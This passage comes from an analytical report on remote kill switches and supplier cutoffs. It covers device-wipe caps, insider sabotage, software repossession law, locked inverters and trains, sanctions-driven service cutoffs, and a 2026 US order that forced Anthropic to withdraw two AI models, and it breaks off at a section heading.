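| 50 | 25 | 150 | about 67 days |

Making the cap ten times stricter cuts losses by a factor of ten but makes a legitimate mass wipe take ten times as long. The product of the two is *d* × *N* whatever the cap, so the only way to improve one without worsening the other is to detect attacks sooner. A cap can also help with detection, because someone who tries to wipe 80,000 devices under a cap of 500 will hit the limit almost immediately, and the console can then alert every administrator.

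Companies need to wipe few devices in ordinary work. If a fifth of Stryker's 56,000 employees left each year and each returned one or two devices, the company would wipe between 45 and 90 devices on a typical working day. Even a cap of 50 wipes an hour would rarely delay that work.

A cap on how quickly administrators can disable devices has a drawback in an emergency. If malicious software is spreading from laptop to laptop, they may want to disable the whole fleet within minutes, and a cap that delays them for a week would keep them from stopping it in time. A sensible compromise is to set different caps for different commands. Disconnecting a laptop from the network is easy to undo, so the console could allow administrators to disconnect many laptops quickly while strictly limiting wipes. An intruder could still halt the company's work for an afternoon, but couldn't destroy its data as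 quickly.

Caps have two other weaknesses. If an administrator can raise the limit, so can an attacker who has stolen their account, so the limit has to be enforced by someone without using that account, such as the console's supplier. A cap also restricts how many devices can be wiped but not which ones, so the 250 laptops that an attacker can wipe in half an hour might include those of everyone who knows how to restore the rest.

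### Staged delivery and separate consoles

Staged delivery sends a change to a small group of devices first, then to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company already staged new versions of its main software, sending them to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to other customers. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the detection rules, which CrowdStrike had designed to go out quickly in response to new threats. CrowdStrike has since introduced stages for the rules too, with a waiting period after each, and given customers more control over when they receive them.

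The first group has to be small. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, it would still have disabled 85,000, slightly more than Stryker lost. Waiting between groups also leaves customers in the last group without protection against a new threat for longer.

Staging works better against mistakes than against attackers. If a faulty file crashes computers, the crashes show up in the first group, but an attacker can write a file that does nothing until a chosen date, after it has passed every stage. An attacker who controls the console may also be able to skip the stages.

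Separate consoles also limit the damage by reducing the number of devices that any one account can reach. The attack on Viasat hit one section of its network, which served mainly households, and spared the government and mobile customers whom Viasat managed directly on the same satellite. If Stryker had divided its 80,000 devices equally among eight consoles, an intruder in one of them could have wiped only 10,000.

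But eight consoles also give attackers eight targets. If each were as likely to be compromised as a single console, the expected number of wiped devices would stay the same, since compromises would happen eight times as often but each would wipe an eighth as many devices. The company would still be much less likely to lose everything at once, and could use the surviving devices to coordinate the recovery. This benefit depends on the consoles being independent, as with paired sensors. If one Global Administrator account can open all eight, that account is a single point of failure.

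## Insiders and suppliers who misuse a stop they legitimately hold

The Stryker attacker had to steal an administrator account, but some people legitimately hold a stop and misuse it to take revenge or win a payment dispute. Authentication can't prevent this, because the command is genuine even though its purpose is wrong. Protection has to come from outside the command channel, such as a colleague who must agree first or a notice period long enough for a customer to go to court.

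### Departing employees

Davis Lu became a software developer at the industrial company Eaton in 2007. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access, he began to sabotage the company's servers. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, by 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that kept starting new tasks until the servers crashed. He had also written a function called "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of user accounts. The function did nothing as long as his account was active. When the company disabled the account on 9 September 2019, the code locked out thousands of users around the world.

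A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and on 21 August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the prosecutors' release from Washington, the company placed Lu on leave that September day, but the local US Attorney's release, the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, states that it dismissed him. Leave fits better with both releases' account that his employment ended in October.

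Lu's code worked on the same principle as the chip Nitzberg proposed, which runs only while approval keeps arriving. The approval was Lu's employment, so closing his account quickly, the usual precaution against a departing insider, became the trigger for the stop.

Revoking access promptly when someone is dismissed is still a good precaution, and it would probably have prevented the attack that Judge Boggs described in *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed*, a 2015 appeal ruling. A contractor at Toyota lost his job on the evening of 23 August 2012, and a few hours later someone used his account and his Toyota-owned laptop to disable several of the company's servers. To stop Lu, Eaton needed an earlier control, such as requiring a second developer to read any code before it ran on a live server. According to a court filing cited in *Developer gets 4 years for activating network "kill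 switch"* (Belanger, 2025), the malicious code ran on a server that only Lu could access, so colleagues were unlikely to find it by chance.

In the Texas case, the employer did close the laid-off worker's account, but that didn't keep him out. Some car dealers who lend to risky borrowers fit a device that can sound the horn or stop the engine from starting when a payment is late. Texas Auto Center in Austin had 1,100 customers with such devices. In February 2010 it laid off Omar Ramos-Lopez, aged 20. Police said he got back into the system with a former colleague's password and disabled more than 100 cars or set off their horns. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) reprints *Wired*'s account, in which he first looked up customers by name, then found that he could call up the whole list and worked through it alphabetically.

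Police arrested Ramos-Lopez on 17 March and charged him with felony breach of computer security. Some drivers had missed work without pay and had to hire tow trucks, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010). By then he was strictly an outsider, though he knew the system and apparently a colleague's password. A stronger login would have helped, as would a daily limit on how many cars each account could disable, because a dealer of that size rarely has a reason to disable more than a few a day. With a limit of five, disabling 100 cars would have taken him 20 days.

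Donald Trump's personal Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes on 2 November 2017. Twitter first blamed human error, then said a customer support employee had deactivated the account on their last day (KQED, *Twitter Employee Blamed for Deleting President's Account*, 2017). The worker was in fact a contractor who had been in the job for about four months (BuzzFeed News, *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President’s Twitter Account*). Bahtiyar Duysak came forward as the contractor at the end of the month (Fortune, *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump’s Account*, 2017). He told TechCrunch that a user had reported the account near the end of his last shift. He had started the deactivation as a parting gesture but said he had not meant to take the account down (The Washington Times, 2017).

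Duysak's job was to handle such reports, and he used the tool Twitter had given him for it. After the Stryker attack, CISA advised requiring a second approval for sensitive actions, but deactivating an account is routine for a support team, and only the target was unusual in this case. Twitter could have required a second approval for a short list of accounts, such as those of heads of state, without slowing the team's ordinary work. The damage was slight because Twitter could restore the account within minutes, while Lu's employer had to find and remove code that Lu had tried to hide.

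### Revlon and the law of electronic self-help

Suppliers who misuse a stop want to be paid, a more respectable motive than revenge. In 1989 the cosmetics company Revlon hired Logisticon, a small Californian software firm, to write inventory software for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. On 9 October 1990 Revlon said it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments because the software had never worked properly. Early on 16 October Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that both distribution centres shut down for three days and that Revlon sent hundreds of workers home.

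A few hours later, Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, faxed Revlon to say he had been "forced into using the only leverage available". He offered to restore the software within hours of an agreement on payment. He called the shutdown a repossession and denied destroying any data. Revlon called the shutdown extortion and sued. Logisticon restored the software on 19 October, and the companies later settled on undisclosed terms.

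Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* reports an unpaid bill of $180,000 and Revlon's claim that up to $60 million of goods could not leave the warehouses. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) puts the delayed deliveries at $20 million. These figures count goods that were delayed rather than lost, and Revlon had a reason to choose a large number, but even the lower figure is more than 100 times the bill. A supplier's leverage in such a dispute depends on how badly the customer needs the system, not on whether the software works or the customer owes the money.

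Lawyers call this "self-help", which means enforcing a right without going to court. American commercial law already allowed it for physical goods. If a borrower defaulted, a secured lender could take back a machine, or disable it where it stood, provided there was no "breach of the peace". Gitter pointed out that this condition exists to prevent violence, so it hardly restrains a supplier who does everything by telephone. Courts had even tolerated some deception. In one nineteenth-century case, creditors posed as piano tuners to get into a house and repossess a piano. A customer in default also generally couldn't recover damages for business lost through a repossession. Revlon had a better argument under federal computer-crime law. It had given Logisticon access to develop and test software, so using that access to disable the software arguably exceeded what Revlon had authorised.

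Early court rulings differed. In 1988 a court in Oklahoma issued an injunction against a supplier that used a shut-off device without telling the customer, but in 1991 a federal court in Minnesota upheld a supplier's deactivation of leased software because the contract permitted it. Gitter wanted to bar repossession in most software disputes because the damage could far exceed the value of the software. He saw some case for it when a small supplier faces a customer rich enough to afford years of litigation, as Logisticon did, but he thought the harm to the supplier's reputation would make the victory short-lived.

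In July 1999 a national body of lawyers that drafts model laws for American states approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA. Its original version let suppliers disable software if the customer had separately agreed to this and received 15 days' notice, according to *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. Supporters argued that small software companies needed an efficient way to enforce their rights, according to SCL's *UCITA*. Wiggin and Dana noted that without the act, customers were exposed to shut-off devices unless they had negotiated protection. The act's many opponents included the attorneys general of 25 states, according to Kaner's *Closing Notes on UCITA* (1999).

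In 2002 the drafters backed down and banned electronic self-help, the first change listed in their announcement, *Amendments to UCITA approved*. Suppliers would instead have a faster route through the courts. *Free Speech for Software Critics?* (Cox, 2002) reported that the head of one campaign group still complained that companies could disable software for "perceived misuse" after reasonable notice. On 31 July 2003 the drafters withdrew their support for the whole act, citing political opposition, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Develoments of Note* (2003).

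Only Virginia and Maryland had enacted it. Virginia did so before the 2002 ban, and its version still permitted electronic self-help in August 2026. The conditions in the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* are much stricter than those in the original model:

- The customer must agree to the remedy separately. Accepting a licence that mentions it somewhere isn't enough.
- The supplier must give 45 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and name a person the customer can contact about it.
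- No supplier may use the remedy in mass-market sales.
- Even with consent and notice, a supplier may not disable software if it has reason to know that this will substantially harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that affects outsiders.

A customer can claim damages for a wrongful shutdown, in some cases including damages for lost business that the licence excludes. A court can also forbid the shutdown in advance, and the notice period makes this practical. If Logisticon had given notice on 9 October 1990, the day Revlon withheld payment, Virginia's rule would have barred it from disabling the software before 23 November. Revlon actually sued on 22 October, and the court set a hearing for 15 November, which would have been in time. Under the 15-day rule, Logisticon could have disabled the software on 24 October, three weeks before the hearing.

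### Inverters and trains that locked automatically

On 15 November 2024, inverters that convert current from solar panels into the kind a house uses, made by the Chinese company Deye, stopped working in several countries and displayed a message that they were not allowed there. Borncity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024), a post on a German technology blog, links this to a sales dispute. The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters that Deye builds for it, and has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other firms had been importing Deye-branded inverters, and Sol-Ark had gone to court to enforce that right.

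Deye gave a different explanation to heise online for its article *Photovoltaics*, saying that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message and that it had not controlled them remotely. According to Deye, the devices regularly check whether they are authorised, and the warning had appeared automatically. Deye said the check was for safety, because its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the US that are not certified to American standards. Sol-Ark said that it had no control over Deye's actions and that the affected inverters were not its products. It offered their owners discounted replacements until the end of the year.

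Deye's claim that the problem was limited to a few pop-ups in the United States is hard to accept. Borncity collected reports from Canada, Panama and Puerto Rico, and one reader wrote that his inverter in Costa Rica had stopped too, leaving him without power or running water for 16 days until Deye sent him an unlocking code. These reports are unverified. In a statement on 19 November, rival manufacturers EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024) also described a real shutdown, with homeowners' inverters no longer working and messages that mentioned exclusivity agreements, though both companies stood to gain customers from the affair.

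Even if Deye is right that nobody sent a command, somebody at Deye wrote the check and decided which inverters would fail it. Borncity understood that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which would suggest that the check depended on information from outside the device. Under the Virginia Code (2014), a limit that operates automatically "without regard to breach", such as the end of a trial period, doesn't count as self-help. But a supplier can't use that exception to build in an automatic penalty for breaking a contract. Virginia wrote the rule for software licences, so it may not apply to inverters. Deye's defence still looks weak by the rule's logic, because Deye tied the check to the terms of its distribution contracts. The homeowners who bore the loss had never signed those contracts.

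A Polish dispute concerns a similar automatic lock. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, was overhauling Impuls trains for the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. The trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag, would not start after the overhaul, although SPS had followed the manual. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who extracted and analysed the software from the trains' computers. They presented their findings at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, in December 2023.

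The researchers found code that would immobilise a train under certain conditions. One version locked a train that had stood for a long time at the coordinates of certain workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. Another locked a train after a component was replaced. They also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released the lock. A driver or mechanic who didn't know about the code would have seen only a train that had broken down after an outside repair, and might well have blamed the repairer.

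Newag denied putting the locks in its software. It called the story a smear by competitors and argued that the researchers' tampering could have made the trains unsafe. By the end of 2024 it had sued both SPS and the researchers, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition. The researchers' strongest evidence against the tampering theory is that they found locks on trains belonging to several operators, including trains that SPS had not overhauled. That doesn't prove who ordered the code or why, but the coordinates of competitors' workshops are hard to explain as either a safety feature or a malfunction.

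If the researchers are right, the case is worse than Revlon's in one respect, because the stop was disguised as a fault. Logisticon admitted within hours that it had disabled the software and said what it wanted. When a stop looks like a fault, the customer has nobody to negotiate with and no evidence to take to a judge until someone reverse-engineers the code.

### The farm machines from Melitopol

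Many people welcomed the remote locking of stolen farm machines in the spring of 2022. On 1 May, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters there, they found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed local contact, did not make clear whether Deere or the dealer had sent the command. The contact said the thieves were looking for a way round the lock and might still sell the machines for parts.

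This use of a kill switch is easy to defend. Soldiers had taken the machines by force, the dealer had no working court to turn to, and the lock hurt only the thieves and their customers. It may also have made further theft less attractive. Someone in the dealer's position would want this power, just as the owner of a stolen phone wants to be able to erase it.

The writer Cory Doctorow replied a week later that the story should worry farmers everywhere. A lock that works on a stolen harvester in Chechnya also works on one that a farmer in Iowa owns. Deere already used software to control who could repair its machines. Doctorow argued that anyone who broke into Deere's systems or pressured the company could immobilise tractors across a country at harvest time. The same remote control lets a government use suppliers to enforce sanctions.

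Doctorow's argument and the defence of the Melitopol lock can both be right. A manufacturer could offer protection against theft without keeping so much power, by letting the owner hold the credentials that lock and unlock a machine. The dealer could then have locked its own stock. The drawbacks are that owners lose passwords, and that soldiers can threaten an owner standing next to the machine more easily than a company in Illinois. Most farmers in peacetime are far more likely to have a dispute with the manufacturer than with an army, so for them those drawbacks seem worth accepting.

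### Power that nobody is known to have used

The controversies over Deye and Deere began after machines had stopped. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, investigated whether suppliers could remotely stop its buses, without waiting for an incident. It drove two electric buses into a mountain facility, where the rock blocked outside radio signals, and tested what each could send and receive. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

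Ruter published its findings that autumn. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for updates and diagnostics, and could use a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card to reach the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The onboard cameras were not connected to the internet, which removed one worry about spying.

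Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, planned to, or installed code for that purpose. Yutong said that it obeyed local law, used the data only for maintenance and improvement, and stored it encrypted in a data centre in Frankfurt. Ruter's results don't contradict this. But Yutong's assurances don't bind an intruder in its network or a government that gives it orders, and Ruter could not test what Yutong would do under pressure. The comparison with the bus from VDL, a European maker, is also limited because that bus was older, and many new Western vehicles also accept updates over the air.

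Ruter's remedies focused on remote access. Removing the SIM card would disconnect the bus but also end the remote services the operator had paid for. Ruter preferred to delay incoming updates so it could inspect them first, and to set stricter security requirements in future purchases. An inspection would catch a crude stop command but might miss a condition buried in a large update. If the researchers are right about Newag's trains, its customers missed such a condition.

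The US Federal Communications Commission has since taken a blunter approach to inverters, adding foreign-produced ones to its Covered List, a register of equipment it considers a security risk. Being on the list generally keeps new models from getting the approval they need for sale. An inverter counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and meets a threshold for American components of 65% through 2028 and 75% from 2029, according to *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*, a white paper from SunSpec, an industry group that certifies such equipment.

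This makes it harder for a foreign government to use a manufacturer against American homes. It doesn't address a manufacturer's own motives, because an American inverter with a remote shut-off and an authorisation check like Deye's could still meet the threshold. Europe has also restricted Chinese inverters. In November 2026, PV Tech reported an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the European restrictions could cut solar installations by 6% across half the continent. PV Tech also covered the American ban, in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*.

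## Sanctions and wartime cutoffs of foreign software, cloud and satellite services

A government can often disable an organisation abroad without access to its systems, by forbidding the organisation's suppliers to serve it. A supplier that obeys a sanction may have no dispute with the customer, unlike Logisticon, which disabled Revlon's software to get paid. The US directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models in June 2026 also worked through the supplier.

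### How a ban becomes a shutdown

A government imposing sanctions usually names a person or organisation and bans everyone under its jurisdiction from dealing with them. The US sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, for example, bar Americans from providing them with money, goods or technology. Anyone who breaks the ban risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info. Once a technology supplier's lawyers decide the ban applies to a customer, an administrator can close the customer's account. Email, documents and logins often depend on that account, so the customer can lose them all within hours.

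Many suppliers go further than the law requires, which lawyers call over-compliance. Suppose a supplier earns $5,000 a year from a customer and fears a $1 million fine for serving it. Dropping the customer pays off if the supplier thinks the chance of the fine is above 0.5%, even ignoring prison and legal fees. A supplier can therefore have good reason to drop a customer even when it believes that serving them is almost certainly legal.

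Companies outside the sanctioning country share this fear. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) points out that Washington can cut European banks off from the dollar clearing system. For a large bank, that threat outweighs almost any fine a European regulator might impose.

### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch lender whose main shareholder was Russia's Alfa Bank. It had €174 million of equity and made a profit of €27 million in 2020 (Sterling, 2022, *Amsterdam Trade Bank, part of Russia's Alfa Bank, declared bankrupt*). After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States imposed sanctions on the bank in April 2022. It went bankrupt on 22 April, eight days after Microsoft took its IT systems offline.

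GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* describes what else the bank lost. Amazon gave notice that it would stop providing cloud storage, and another supplier stopped connecting the bank to SEPA, the euro payment network. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts. Depositors had been withdrawing money, and the bank's assets had fallen by about a third since the invasion began. It would probably have failed even with working email, because even a solvent bank can't do business without making payments.

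The loss of the IT systems also made the bankruptcy harder to manage. The court-appointed trustees needed the bank's emails and records, but Microsoft refused them full access for fear of American penalties, according to Techzine's *Microsoft hinders Amsterdam Trade Bank’s bankruptcy case*. A Dutch court then ordered Microsoft to provide access or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. Microsoft therefore risked penalties whether or not it gave the trustees access. The US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) can resolve such conflicts by issuing a licence, and its *General License No. 32* allowed companies to wind down their dealings with the bank until 12 July.

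The Dutch deposit guarantee scheme paid depositors €641 million within a month, according to *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024), a factsheet from DNB, the Dutch central bank. Amsterdam Trade Bank's 93 employees in the Netherlands had no such protection. Sebastiaan Bennink, a sanctions lawyer, told GTR that the bankruptcy of such a small bank would do little harm to the Russian government.

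### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. In November 2024, its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Quell (2025) reports in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that by May, Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss provider Proton, and British banks had blocked his accounts.

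Court staff told Quell that Microsoft had cancelled the address. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". But heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that a company spokesperson had already spoken of a process that led to the exclusion of "the sanctioned official" from its services. Both statements can be true if Microsoft kept serving the court while Khan lost his account, but they don't establish who closed it. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites a report that, in Microsoft's version, the court itself moved Khan to Proton. If so, the threat of sanctions was enough to make the customer carry out the cutoff itself.

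By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 court officials. When one of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, booked a hotel in France through Expedia, Expedia cancelled the reservation, according to *How the American Cloud Rules Over Europe* (2026). Expedia is American, so it was probably obeying the ban. The Dutch cloud provider ProcoliX is a better example of over-compliance. It gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), when the sanctions still covered only individuals and even American companies could serve the court.

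Accounts differ on how much the sanctions damaged the court's work. A lawyer for one of its American prosecutors told Quell in 2025 that the investigation into atrocities in Sudan had stopped. The prosecutor was then suing for protection from the sanctions, so his lawyer had a reason to stress the damage, though American staff did risk prosecution. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, later told Justice Info that work in the prosecutor's office had slowed during the first few months but that the sanctions were not stopping investigations.

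The court used the time to prepare for further US sanctions. It backed up evidence, and in October 2025 confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

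On 9 October the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court and gave American companies six months to end their business with it. In November, Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) still listed Microsoft's services among the court's losses, so the move may not be complete. In 2022 the prosecutor's office signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company, for a cloud service to manage and analyse evidence. That service would be much harder to replace than office software, because the court would have to move large case files while preserving a reliable record of who handled them.

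### Nayara Energy

The European Union added the Indian company Nayara Energy to its Russia sanctions on 18 July 2025. Nayara runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Within ten days of the listing, Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, including employees' Outlook and Teams accounts. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data although it had paid for its licences in full, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

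Nayara sued for breach of contract and turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for temporary email. The Delhi High Court issued notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court therefore never had to decide whether EU sanctions required the suspension. Nayara argued that Microsoft had relied solely on its own interpretation of the sanctions. The quick reversal suggests that they left Microsoft some choice, though the company was still discussing the matter with the EU.

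Nayara had bigger problems than losing email. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the refinery's lower output to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Shipping is harder to restore by court order than an email account, which can be back in minutes, because a court can't easily make a foreign shipowner send a tanker.

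### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to command troops and fly drones. Three unnamed people told Reuters that in 2022 Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav during a Ukrainian offensive in the Kherson region. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* adds that Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces there. Drones lost their video links and the encirclement stalled, according to Particle News' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

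SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Five people told Reuters (2025) that Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations. Their accounts are good evidence of an outage, but fewer sources support the claim that Musk ordered it. The episode is separate from a disputed story about Starlink coverage in Crimea that same month.

By late 2025 Russian units were using Starlink too, on drones that attacked a main Ukrainian supply road. In early 2026 SpaceX introduced speed limits, which cut off terminals on fast-moving drones, and a whitelist of approved terminals. Ukraine's defence ministry verified the terminals, and the list changed once a day, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*. The whitelist acts as a remote stop by withholding service from any terminal that isn't on it. Ukrainian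 drones could still fly fast because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

On 14 October SpaceX restricted Ukraine's own drones, which began losing their Starlink connection above 160 km/h, and several missions failed. The limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. The week before, the United States had threatened to stop sharing intelligence and block arms deliveries unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

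Musk gave another reason, according to *'Ukraine Military Violated Starlink Terms of Service'* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian system for drone attacks and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. A Ukrainian military source had given 160 km/h as the limit for standard terminals, so the first day's restriction looks like the removal of a special exemption. But Musk's explanation doesn't account for the much lower limit on the second day or its reversal on the third. Political pressure would explain those changes better. Either way, SpaceX could readily restrict Ukraine with the speed limits it had introduced against Russia.

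### Whether cutoffs change behaviour

A government may use a cutoff to make the target concede something or to take away a capability. These aims need different tests of success, because a cutoff that disables a drone has worked even if the enemy concedes nothing.

| Target | Apparent aim | Main loss | Concession | Move to other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Punish Russia for the invasion | The whole business | None; Russia kept fighting | Too late |
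| ICC, from 2025 | End cases against Americans and Israelis | Officials' accounts, contractors, time | None announced | openDesk and Proton |
| Nayara, 2025 | Reduce Russia's oil income | Email for days, shipping for longer | None known | Rediff, as a stopgap |
| Russian forces, early 2026 | Stop drone attacks | Starlink links | Not the aim | Building a satellite network, Rassvet |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Reportedly, stop refinery attacks | Fast drone links, several missions | Dispute unresolved in late October | Seeking alternatives |

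These cutoffs have a poor record as coercion. The bank couldn't end the war, and Nayara's managers couldn't change Russian policy. The ICC controls its own cases, but withdrawing them under threat would destroy its claim to independence. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the October sanctions, he said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The court's president replied that it would continue its full mandate, according to *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026).

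These cases probably understate how well coercion works, since a target that gives in to a private threat is never visibly cut off. Ukraine is the most likely case of successful pressure because it depends heavily on Starlink, it could meet the reported demand by ordering its forces to stop certain attacks, and SpaceX can tighten or relax the limits day to day. But Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, expected no quick solution.

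Each use of a cutoff also makes later ones less effective, because customers prepare alternatives. Suppose an organisation would lose €10 million if its supplier cut it off, and could keep an alternative ready for €200,000 a year. The alternative is worth paying for if the organisation puts the annual chance of a cutoff above 2%. Each public cutoff raises that estimate, even among customers who were never targets. A determined target may build its own network. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) describes Russia's Rassvet network as a rival to Starlink for missile command vehicles, although Russia would probably have wanted its own military network anyway.

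### Europe's responses and their costs

European governments first tried to limit over-compliance. Dutch ministers told parliament in December 2025 that they were talking to the court's suppliers to prevent it. Such talks take little effort and may reassure a supplier who misunderstands the rules, but they can't help one who correctly fears American penalties.

The EU also has a blocking statute, which can prohibit European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it the "nuclear option" but was discussing with the European Commission how to activate it quickly. The statute would legally require a company like ProcoliX to keep serving the court, but would not protect it from the US government.

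Moving to European suppliers removes more of the risk, but customers have to pay for the new systems and staff have to learn them. The ICC's member states had long insisted on "zero growth" in its budget, and a former registrar, Herman von Hebel, told Justice Info that this had harmed its IT security. Sanctions also diverted staff from cases to contingency planning. ProcoliX was itself European, so customers also need suppliers that can operate without American banks, software and cloud services.

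### The case for cutoffs as a lawful alternative to force

Governments that want to stop an invasion or a campaign of drone attacks have few nonviolent options. Cutting off Russian terminals made drones less useful without the need to bomb the units that flew them. Economic sanctions let countries act against Russia without sending soldiers. Sanctions can also be easier to undo than an attack, as when President Biden lifted Trump's earlier sanctions on ICC officials within months of taking office. Targets can challenge them in court, as three ICC judges were doing when the October sanctions were imposed.

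This defence is strongest when the government publishes the legal basis, names the target and gives suppliers time to wind down. The October sanctions on the ICC meet those conditions, though many of America's allies reject their purpose. The restrictions on Ukraine's drones don't meet them, because SpaceX gave no warning and it was unclear what the rule was or who had ordered it.

Even a justified cutoff should not deprive customers of their own records. Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees and Nayara both went to court to regain access to data that a supplier held. Sanctions could include a standing licence that lets customers export their data for, say, 30 days after losing the service. A government might reasonably exclude military users, for whom a month's access to maps or targeting data could be worth more than the service.

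## Cutting off deployed AI models: the 2026 export order and the Pentagon dispute

When Microsoft suspended service to Nayara and Amsterdam Trade Bank, its other customers kept theirs. In June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to withhold two AI models from all foreigners, and Americans lost access too. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier, partly because it feared the company might switch off the military's AI.

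### From the letter to the restart

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence programme. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The directive cited national security without giving details. It came from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It disabled both models for everyone within hours and kept its other models running.

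On 26 June, the government approved limited access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained in the meantime. This smaller AI system screens requests to block the technique that had alarmed officials. It stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

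Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious security problems, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments, some of them continuing earlier work, so it isn't clear which ones the government required.

### A grave flaw or a minor one

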